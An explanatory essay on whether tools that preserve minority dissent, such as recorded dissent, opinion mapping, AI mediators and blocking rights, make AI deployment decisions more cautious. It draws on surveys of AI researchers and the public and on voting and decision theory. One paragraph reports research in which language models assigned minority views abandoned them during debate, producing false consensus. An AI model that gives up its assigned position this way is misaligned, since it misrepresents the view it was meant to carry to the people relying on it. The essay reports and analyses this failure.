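# Do tools that preserve dissent favor caution about AI, or protect the opponents of caution equally?

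## What preserving dissent means, and three senses of neutrality

A dissent-preserving tool is a procedure or software that keeps minority views visible, or gives them weight or power, instead of merging them into a consensus. Courts have long published dissenting opinions, and newer examples include software that maps clusters of opinion and language models that draft statements on a group's behalf. People who work on AI policy often recommend such tools because a warning of catastrophe may come from only a few people. But the tools would also protect dissenters who think the warnings are mistaken, so it is an open question whether they make decisions about AI more cautious.

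Suppose a panel of ten must advise on whether to release a new AI system. Nine members vote to release it. The tenth thinks the system could help someone build a biological weapon, and votes to hold it back. Under majority rule the panel advises release, and unless somebody writes down the tenth member's reasons, the people who act on the advice may never learn of them. The same thing can happen when nine members want to hold the system back and the tenth thinks that they have misread the test results and that release is safe.

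Companies do run panels like this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to deploy, set up a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members, and the chair decides what the group recommends. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to deploy, and the board can reverse that decision. These rules may not last. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company considered the framework outdated for the systems it was building.

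### How consensus loses a minority

Some people suppress their dissent before any vote is counted. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list peer pressure among the obstacles to good deliberation, because like-minded communities reinforce conformity and punish members who break with the shared view. Speaking up is harder for junior members facing senior ones, because the junior members may fear isolation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that private submissions to a mediator relieve some of this pressure, because nobody has to put their name to an unpopular opinion.

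Something similar happens in debates between language models. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes simulated policy panels in which each model argues from an assigned set of values. Models with a minority perspective often switched to the majority's position during the debate, a failure the paper calls debate capture. This failure is hard to notice because the resulting agreement looks like success. Using a different model for each perspective considerably reduced this false consensus.

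Other dissent survives the discussion but drops out of the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this loss for 18 language models. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked each writer whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. A separately trained model scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each opinion. Opinions from people who said they were in the minority scored lower with every language model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers drew groups at random, the gap shrank to 0.001 or 0.002, so group size alone does not explain it.

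The gap of 0.08 is comparable to the difference between the best and worst summarizers on the same measure, which was only 0.05 to 0.1. The scoring model weakens the evidence, since its ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. The comparison also put all self-described minorities in one group, whatever their views on tariffs or AI. It is therefore evidence that summaries underrepresent minority views in general, but not warnings in particular.

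Some tools are designed to find agreement. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers objects that the opinion-mapping platform Polis highlights statements with support across groups, so that divisive views fade into the background. Wichers also objects that Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group to endorse, treats non-agreement as failure. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that approval of such statements may mean that participants have integrated their views, or only that they have found a wording everyone can tolerate.

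### Four powers

In rising order of power, a tool can record the tenth member's view, display it, give it extra weight, or let it block the decision.

When someone records her dissent, she attaches her reasons to the file and the decision goes ahead unchanged, but a later inquiry can establish who knew what. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, builds on this practice. Staff comments on a risk report go to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy before those two approve the report, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

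Displaying dissent means showing it to the people who decide, or to the public. Under Anthropic's policy, when a risk report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must publish a critique, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. A reviewer who thought the report too gloomy could publish that as freely as one who thought it complacent. Wichers describes how the Japanese party Team Mirai used a chatbot to collect more than 6,000 suggestions from voters, and learned that a significant minority doubted a popular proposal to cut the consumption tax. The party still had to decide whether to represent the doubters, and it chose to do so.

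Displaying dissent can also backfire. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways of helping juniors who disagreed with their seniors. When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalized. When it also posted a paraphrase of a junior's private message, juniors felt less ownership of the point and could feel less safe. In both cases, seniors often discounted what the AI wrote, and dissenters can end up worse off than before if the group ignores such an intervention.

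Extra weight means that one member counts for more than a tenth of the panel. Tessler and colleagues describe a range of ways to combine preferences, from adding up everyone's scores equally to using only the most dissatisfied person's score. Suppose nine members score full release at 10 and the warner scores it at 0, while a staged release to vetted users gets 7 from each of the nine and 6 from her. Adding up the scores favors full release, 90 to 69, while using only the lowest score favors the staged release, 6 to 0. If nine members instead want to hold the system back and one defends release, the same numbers again produce a staged release under the lowest-score method. The weighting makes the decision more cautious in the first case and less cautious in the second.

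This kind of weighting encourages exaggeration, because a member who would honestly rate full release a 4 gains by rating it a 0. Minorities can also get extra weight unintentionally. The Habermas Machine represented minorities in proportion to their size when it worked from their opinions, but over-weighted them after it processed their critiques.

A blocking right is a minority's power to stop a decision, as distinct from the right to be heard. Under OpenAI's framework, the minority has no such right, because leadership can decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster". Anthropic grants something close to a blocking right in one situation. If the company justifies going ahead largely because rival systems pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve. Either body can therefore block the decision, though a single member of either cannot.

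### Caution, minority and default

The effect of a block depends on the default, meaning what happens if the panel reaches no decision. If an undecided system stays unreleased, a lone warner who blocks a release gets what she wants, while a lone defender who blocks a refusal gains nothing because the system still isn't released. If undecided systems are released on schedule, their positions reverse. Real rules can mix the two defaults. OpenAI requires systems with what it calls High capability to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, so the default is not to release them. But its leadership can act without waiting for the advisory group, so the group's silence doesn't delay a decision.

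Caution means support for slowing, restricting or checking a given AI activity more than is now done. It describes a position on a particular decision rather than a character trait, so someone may want to hold back one model and still oppose a licensing law for all models. The more cautious position may not be the safer one. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Someone who accepts that argument may vote against a lone pause for the sake of safety, but under this definition that is still the less cautious vote.

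Likewise, which side is the minority on AI depends on the group. A cautious minority consists of people in a given group who want more caution than most of its members do, and an anti-caution minority consists of those who want less. The only person on a company's panel who warns about AI might find that most of her neighbors agree with her.

People are poor judges of how unusual their own opinions are. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared writers who thought their opinion was unusual with writers whose opinions software judged unusual in content, and the two groups overlapped by less than ten percent. Some writers held a common position for a rare reason, and would vote with the nine on the ten-member panel. One, for example, welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race.

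### Three senses of neutrality

Calling a tool neutral can mean any of three things. It can mean that the tool's rule is worded so that it would treat the two sides identically if their labels were exchanged. It can mean that minorities of the same size have equal influence on the result, whichever side they are on. Or it can mean that final decisions are no more cautious than they were before the tool was used.

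A small change to the panel's procedure pulls these apart. Suppose that every 9 to 1 vote now leads to a second hearing, where the lone dissenter presents her case and the panel votes again. The rule mentions neither side, so it is neutral. Let *p* be the share of panels in which the majority favors release, so that the dissenter is a warner. Let *w* be the chance that a lone warner turns her panel around, and *d* the chance that a lone defender of release does. Among 100 panels, the number of releases then changes by

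100 × [(1 − *p*) × *d* − *p* × *w*].

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show what can happen under this one rule.

| Panels with a lone warner | Panels with a lone defender | Warner's chance of success | Defender's chance of success | Releases before | Releases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 20% | 20% | 90 | 74 |
| 10 | 90 | 20% | 20% | 10 | 26 |
| 50 | 50 | 40% | 10% | 50 | 35 |
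| 20 | 80 | 40% | 10% | 20 | 20 |

Suppose 90 lone dissenters warn against release and 10 defend it, each in a separate decision. Each has a one-in-five chance of reversing the decision, so the rule is neutral and the dissenters have equal influence. The tool turns 18 releases into refusals and 2 refusals into releases, so the number of releases falls from 90 to 74. Decisions become more cautious because the tool helps people who would otherwise lose, and here most of those people are warners. When most lone dissenters defend release, the same rule makes decisions less cautious.

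Influence can also be unequal. If panels respond to a lone warning four times as often as to a lone reassurance, releases fall from 50 to 35 even when the two kinds of dissenter are equally common. With 20 warners and 80 defenders, the difference in persuasiveness exactly offsets the difference in numbers. Releases stay at 20, although a lone warner is still four times as likely as a lone defender to persuade the panel.

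A critic may therefore be right that the tool has made policy more restrictive, and a designer may also be right that the rule treats everyone alike. A rule with unbiased wording can still produce a tilt, meaning a systematic advantage for one side in influence or in final decisions. So reading the rule alone can't show whether there is a tilt.

### Why the tools might favor caution, and why they might not

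One argument that these tools favor caution is that if warnings about AI tend to come from few people, and those people are penalized for speaking, then ordinary consensus procedures lose more warnings than reassurances, and a tool that restores lost views will restore more warnings. Defenders of this argument add that a panel that wrongly holds a system back can release it next month, but may not be able to undo the harm from a wrong release. OpenAI's framework tracks only risks of severe harm that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable".

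That second point can be a reason to want a tilt toward caution, whether or not one exists. It can also help produce one, because a decision maker who would hold back a system at even a small probability of catastrophe has more reason to act on one credible warning than on one credible reassurance.

The opposing case is that preserving dissent protects any minority. Conformity pressure falls on whoever is alone, and on a panel where nine members want a restriction, that is the person defending release. Many of the reasons for preserving dissent also have nothing to do with danger. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treats dissent as information to be displayed, in the hope of strengthening losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept the result. Wichers values opposition rights and minority protections because they let the losers challenge a decision and later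 revise it. People who argued for release and lost have the same claim to those protections as people who argued for delay and lost.

Opponents of caution can also answer the point about irreversible harm by arguing that delay sometimes has permanent effects. Anthropic, for example, argues that a responsible developer that pauses alone and falls behind may lose its ability to do safety research at all. This reply is stronger against stopping a company's whole research program than against holding one model back for another month of tests.

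Supporters and opponents of caution about AI can both accept that a lone dissenter in a group of ten deserves a hearing. They disagree about which side the dissenter is usually on, and about whether the other nine will shift their views as much in response to a reassurance as to a warning.

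## Surveys and public record: which side has been the minority, 2014 to 2026

Whether protecting lone dissenters makes decisions more cautious depends partly on whether they usually favor caution. Opinion surveys can show which side would be outnumbered in a group of AI researchers, forecasters or ordinary voters, but not on a particular company's panel, because they sample whole professions and countries. Which side is in the minority has varied a good deal with the year, the group and the wording of the question.

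### Machine learning researchers before ChatGPT

In the mid-2010s, few people in machine learning spoke publicly about AI causing human extinction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) described concern about superintelligent machines in some quarters, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

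Early polls gave very different results depending on who was asked. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. But Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. Many of the others came from the small field trying to build general intelligence, so they already took the prospect seriously. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. None of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter said it would never arrive.

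The first large survey of ordinary machine learning researchers also dates from 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, supposing that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave 5% to the worst outcome, "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks, and 12% wanted it to give less.

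In 2016, people expressed concern about AI less often in public than in private questionnaire answers. Those who wanted less safety research were already a small minority, though just under half wanted more.

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the results of the 2022 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports those of the 2023 round.

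| Year of survey | Authors invited from | Replies (response rate) | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Gave that outcome at least 10% | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% | – | 48% |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 (17%) | 5% | 48% | 69% |
| 2023 | 5 conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 38% | 70% |

Support for safety research grew by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022, mainly because the share answering "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. Most of the growth seems to have come by the autumn of 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 machine learning researchers that autumn and found that 68% already wanted AI safety to have more priority.

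The researchers' estimates of the danger didn't grow in the same way. The median stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues separately checked the researchers who had published at the original two conferences and found very similar opinions. Researchers had apparently come to think that the risk deserved more work, but not that it was larger.

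### One sample, several minorities

Opinions varied widely around the median of 5%. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance at 5% or higher, 38% at 10% or higher, and about one in ten at 25% or higher.

Whether people who would act on the risk are a minority therefore depends on their action threshold, the probability of harm at which they would choose to pause or restrict AI. If everyone favored restriction at a 5% chance of disaster, a majority of the 2023 sample would support it. At a 10% threshold, supporters of restriction would be a minority, and at 25% they would be about as outnumbered as the warner on the ten-member panel.

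Researchers can also want more money for safety research without wanting to slow or restrict AI, so support for safety research is not the same as support for caution. The closest question to caution in the 2023 survey was about pace. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, so respondents did not have to worry that only careful developers would slow down.

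About 35% of respondents chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. On a panel with the same mix, each view would be in the minority, and supporters of faster progress would slightly outnumber supporters of slower progress. In the same sample, 70% wanted more safety research.

Opinions were more lopsided about particular dangers. Of 1,345 respondents, 73% thought AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern. Many researchers would therefore share a panel member's worry about biological weapons in general, but she might still be alone in thinking that the model under review could help make one.

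In 2023, 55% of surveyed researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can hold that opinion while privately giving extinction a 5% chance, and a group of such researchers may be unreceptive to warnings.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives his reasons. He said many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and almost any answer based on it could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were carrying out a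 careful risk analysis.

Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, so that junior researchers and those keen to be heard are overrepresented.

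The assumption about superhuman machines probably matters less than Dietterich suggests. AI Impacts also asked random groups of respondents simpler questions, without that assumption, about how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was again 5%, both with no time limit and within the next 100 years. A version that specified human inability to control AI got a median of 10%, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The difference could be chance, since different people answered each version, or a more specific story may have sounded more likely.

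In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered the complaint about who took part in the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given those effects little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

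That is a good reply to the suspicion that committed worriers produced the result, but it is less reassuring about the number itself. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what researchers write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can matter a great deal. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other rare events.

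The surveys are therefore good evidence that most researchers in the sample would not call the risk zero, but they don't reliably show how large those researchers' estimates should be taken to make it. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in 2025 Grace still said the results were coming soon.

### Asking researchers what worries them most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether the few powerful voices in the public debate were representative. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a summary of the paper on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish. The most common answers were malicious use (11%),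 general misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, took the results to suggest that researchers are not concerned about this threat. But the question allowed only one answer, so it measured which worry came first, and no worry was the main concern of a majority. Even malicious use was the main concern of only 11% of respondents, which does not mean the other 89% are unconcerned about criminals using AI. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation because it is already happening. Some of those who answered "malicious use" may also have had catastrophes in mind.

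The University College London team also asked about benefits and risks, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The AI Impacts sample was similarly hopeful in 2023, when 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

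The London survey's sample was larger but probably weaker. Grace notes that its response rate was 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace runs the AI Impacts survey and so has a stake in the comparison, but a low response rate makes it easier for unusual respondents to skew the result. The London team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared, so neither survey reflects what researchers think after the progress of 2025 and 2026.

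### Forecasters and safety leaders

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, compared 80 specialists in various global risks with 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests. After participants had spent months exchanging arguments and revising their estimates, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual estimates varied far more, with the middle 90% running from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

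The debate did little to bring the two groups together. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen for their disagreement, half worried about AI and half skeptical, and gave them several weeks to find out why they disagreed. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. The worried side moved 250 times as far in percentage points, but each side moved by a fifth of its starting estimate. The proportional measure, by which the two sides had equal influence on each other, seems fairer when the starting points are so far apart.

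Estimates are much higher among people who work on AI safety. The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the lowest was 5%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, so the answers don't measure AI risk alone. The organizers also pointed out that people who attend such an event have usually already concluded that the risks deserve their attention.

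A person who says 5% would be typical of the machine learning researchers, more worried than most superforecasters, and the least worried of the summit's 59 respondents. The questions differ, but wording is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. If each group used a tool to protect its minority, that person might need no protection among the researchers, count as a warner among the superforecasters, and count as a skeptic at the summit.

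Even the summit's attendees disagreed about what to do. When the organizers asked where the field should put its resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. As a group, they leaned slightly toward less work on AI systems themselves taking over. One respondent wanted the survey to list a slowdown, pause or moratorium as its own category, and would have given it many more resources.

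### Company leaders and governments

Public statements by powerful people have shifted more sharply than researchers' survey answers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Ng had mocked this position eight years earlier.

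Governments followed in November, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also supported an international scientific report on these risks, which first appeared in 2024. Neither statement committed anyone to slowing down, so both are better evidence of concern than of caution.

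The mood had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment and innovation. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could hold the industry back. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration, which dozens of other countries supported. The two refusals should not both be counted as votes against caution, because the British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

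In 2026 company leaders were again warning about their own products. When ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) appeared in September, both companies were also trying to shape possible government controls, and the report raised the question of what they stood to gain. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) had described companies weakening their own commitments. For a tool that counts minorities inside a company, an executive's decisions are therefore a better guide than speeches, since someone who supports caution in public can still oppose it when deciding about the next model.

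### The public

American voters have mostly favored caution. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 of them for the AI Policy Institute, using the original wording of the extinction statement, and 70% agreed with it. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* warns that the two polls differ in timing and context as well as population. Still, the statement's supporters were a majority of the voters polled and a minority of the students.

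People can agree that something should be a global priority without giving anything up, so polls that force a choice are more useful. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults in 2025 and found 73% in favor of slow, heavily regulated development and 5% in favor of developing AI as fast as possible. An advocacy group might choose favorable wording, but Gallup got a similar result in a survey of about 3,100 adults the same year. In that survey, 80% chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if that slows development, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules.

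The American public and AI experts disagree more about AI's effects than about regulating it. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Many experts evidently expect AI to benefit the country and still want the government to regulate it.

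On a panel of ordinary citizens, the minority needing protection from a dissent-preserving tool would therefore usually be the opponents of caution. But such a panel may often include none of them. If only 5% of the public want the fastest possible development, about 60% of randomly chosen panels of ten will have no member who wants it, and a tool can't preserve a view that nobody on the panel holds. Organizers who want that view heard would have to invite someone who holds it.

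Large majorities for regulation also don't show that most people expect a catastrophe. People can want AI to slow down because of their jobs, their children or their electricity bills. Their poll answers might not predict how they would vote on a panel judging whether a model could help make a weapon.

### Why one line is not enough

The groups so far could almost be arranged on a single line, from most to least cautious. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead use two dimensions: how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time clinical trials need.

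Many chief executives of AI companies are high on the first dimension and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share this outlook, and so concentrate on slowing improvements in AI.

An opposing group treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Its members often favor limits on the use of AI, but not because they expect it to become superintelligent. Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a related attitude in *The left is missing out on AI*, arguing that the American left has come to hate and mock AI while declining to take its potential seriously.

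Kapoor and colleagues belong to neither camp. They take AI's power seriously, expect institutions to set the pace of change, and want both a more resilient society and better-aligned AI systems. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticize bans on AI-enabled legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars. On a panel considering a pause in AI development and then a ban on AI lawyers, they might side with the cautious members on the pause and against them on the ban. A campaigner worried about superintelligence might support the pause and have no opinion on the ban, while a bar association might support only the ban. Each could be in the minority on one vote and in the majority on the next, so a tool that labels people "cautious" once and protects them accordingly will sometimes protect the wrong people.

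The disagreement over open models is similar. Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download and modify, told Axios that a safety report had penalized it for its openness. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is risky too. A rule against releasing such models would count as caution about misuse, but to Mistral it would increase the danger of leaving those decisions to a few companies.

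In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* brought many of these camps together. The Center for AI Safety organized the public statement before Anthropic's shares began trading, and it declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Three years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had signed the same nonprofit's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

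The signatories include Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to build AI as fast as possible, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which promotes open models, and Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

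Accelerationists and people who want stronger AI laws can both sign the statement because its claim that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" can be read in two ways. Constantin reports that the center also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which is the complaint one would expect from people who want stronger laws. An accelerationist could read the claim as an attack on laws that would burden Anthropic's competitors. Software that sorts people by whether they agree with the claim would put Elmore and Verdon in one group, though they would presumably disagree about whether to pause AI development. A tool that kept their reasons as well as their signatures would have a better chance of predicting that disagreement.

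The table below gives the majority and minority views in each group. The questions differ, so percentages cannot be compared between rows.

| Group | Date | Majority view | Minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2016 | None: 48% want more priority for safety research | 12% want less |
| Machine learning researchers | 2022 | 69% want more priority for safety research | 11% want less |
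| AI researchers, on the best pace of progress | 2023 | None | 38% faster, 35% slower, 27% current speed |
| AI researchers, on benefits and risks | 2024 | 54% see more benefits than risks | 9% see more risks than benefits |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 is below 1% | Chance is 1% or more |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, is 25% or more | A quarter put it at about 14% or less |
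| Governments at Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | No public dissent among the signatories |
| Governments at Paris | February 2025 | Sign the declaration | The United States and Britain decline, for different reasons |
| US voters | July 2023 | 70% agree that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 30% do not agree |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 60% do not agree with the same statement | About 40% agree |
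| US adults | 2025 | 73% want slow, heavily regulated development | 5% want the fastest possible development |

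## Formal models of pooling, thresholds and blocking rights

How far outnumbered members can move a decision depends on how the group turns opinions into a result. For simple procedures, one can calculate the effect exactly. A lone member who warns against a release can stop it under one procedure and make no difference under another that looks just as fair.

### Neutrality in voting theory

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only voting rule for two options that meets four modest conditions. Hansen (2009), in notes of the same title, codes a vote for the first option as 1, a vote for the second as −1 and indifference as 0. A voting rule takes the list of votes and returns 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0.

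The rule must always return exactly one of these results. It must treat all voters alike (anonymity), so only the number of votes on each side matters. It must treat the options alike (neutrality), so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. It must also respond to individual votes (positive responsiveness), so if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves toward it, that option wins.

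To prove this, suppose each side has five votes. If all ten voters switch sides, the count is still five to five, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same, while neutrality requires it to reverse. Only a tie meets both requirements, so equal numbers must produce a tie. Positive responsiveness then means one extra vote breaks the tie and further votes for the same side can't undo its win, so the rule must be simple majority rule.

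A tool that changes how votes turn into decisions must therefore violate at least one of the four conditions. Giving particular members extra votes violates anonymity. Requiring eight votes out of ten for a release violates neutrality, because a panel that splits six to four for release refuses it and would still refuse if all ten members switched sides. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* describes how critics use May's theorem against such requirements, which keep anonymity but not neutrality.

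A blocking right can be formally neutral and still favor one side in practice. Suppose a ten-member panel needs eight votes to release a system and eight to refuse it, and otherwise makes no decision. This rule treats all voters alike and both options alike. It gives up only positive responsiveness, since one switched vote doesn't break a five-to-five tie. But when the panel fails to decide, the system is still either in use or not in use, so the default favors one side.

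The theorem doesn't apply to tools that only record or display dissent, because they change what voters know, not how votes are counted. Nor does it show that departing from neutrality is wrong, and criminal courts do this deliberately when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But it does mean that anyone who wants a minority to win votes it would otherwise lose must say which of the theorem's conditions they are giving up, and why.

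### When a small probability justifies a pause

Votes also don't show how worried people are. Someone who votes for release may see no danger, or may put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and find that acceptable. If panel members give probabilities instead, the panel needs an action threshold, and decision theory has a formula for it.

Let *q* be the probability that releasing the system would cause a catastrophe. If the panel pauses and the system was safe, it pays *N*, the cost of a needless pause. If it releases the system and the danger was real, it pays *M*, the cost of a missed catastrophe. Both are costs over and above those of the right decision. The expected cost of pausing is (1 − *q*) × *N*, and the expected cost of releasing is *q* × *M*. Pausing is cheaper when *q* × *M* is larger than (1 − *q*) × *N*, which is the same as

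*q* > *N* / (*N* + *M*).

If a needless pause costs 1 and a missed catastrophe costs 49, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

Doctors use this reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If we replace the treatment with a pause, *B* is 49 and *H* is 1, so the threshold is again 2%.

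In the medical version, the threshold depends heavily on judgments that have nothing to do with probability. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm whether or not it was needed, and a catastrophe does 50. A pause that fully averts the catastrophe then prevents a net 49 units of harm, as before. If it averts only half of the expected harm, perhaps because a rival releases a similar system, the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues give for such cases raises the threshold from 2% to 4%. The threshold rises to 12% for someone who also gives the harm from delay three times as much weight.

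Ten people who all put the danger at 1% can therefore disagree about whether to pause. A member who thinks a missed catastrophe is 999 times as bad as a needless pause has a threshold of 0.1% and wants to stop. A member who thinks it is nine times as bad has a threshold of 10% and wants to proceed. A better method of combining their probabilities wouldn't settle this, because they already agree on the probability. The examples below assume that the panel has agreed to count the harm of a needless pause as 1 and that of a missed catastrophe as 49, which may be harder than agreeing on the danger.

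Even when people agree on the costs, they may not follow the formula. Doctors often find its thresholds implausibly far from the ones they use, and Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest this is one reason few clinics have adopted the formula.

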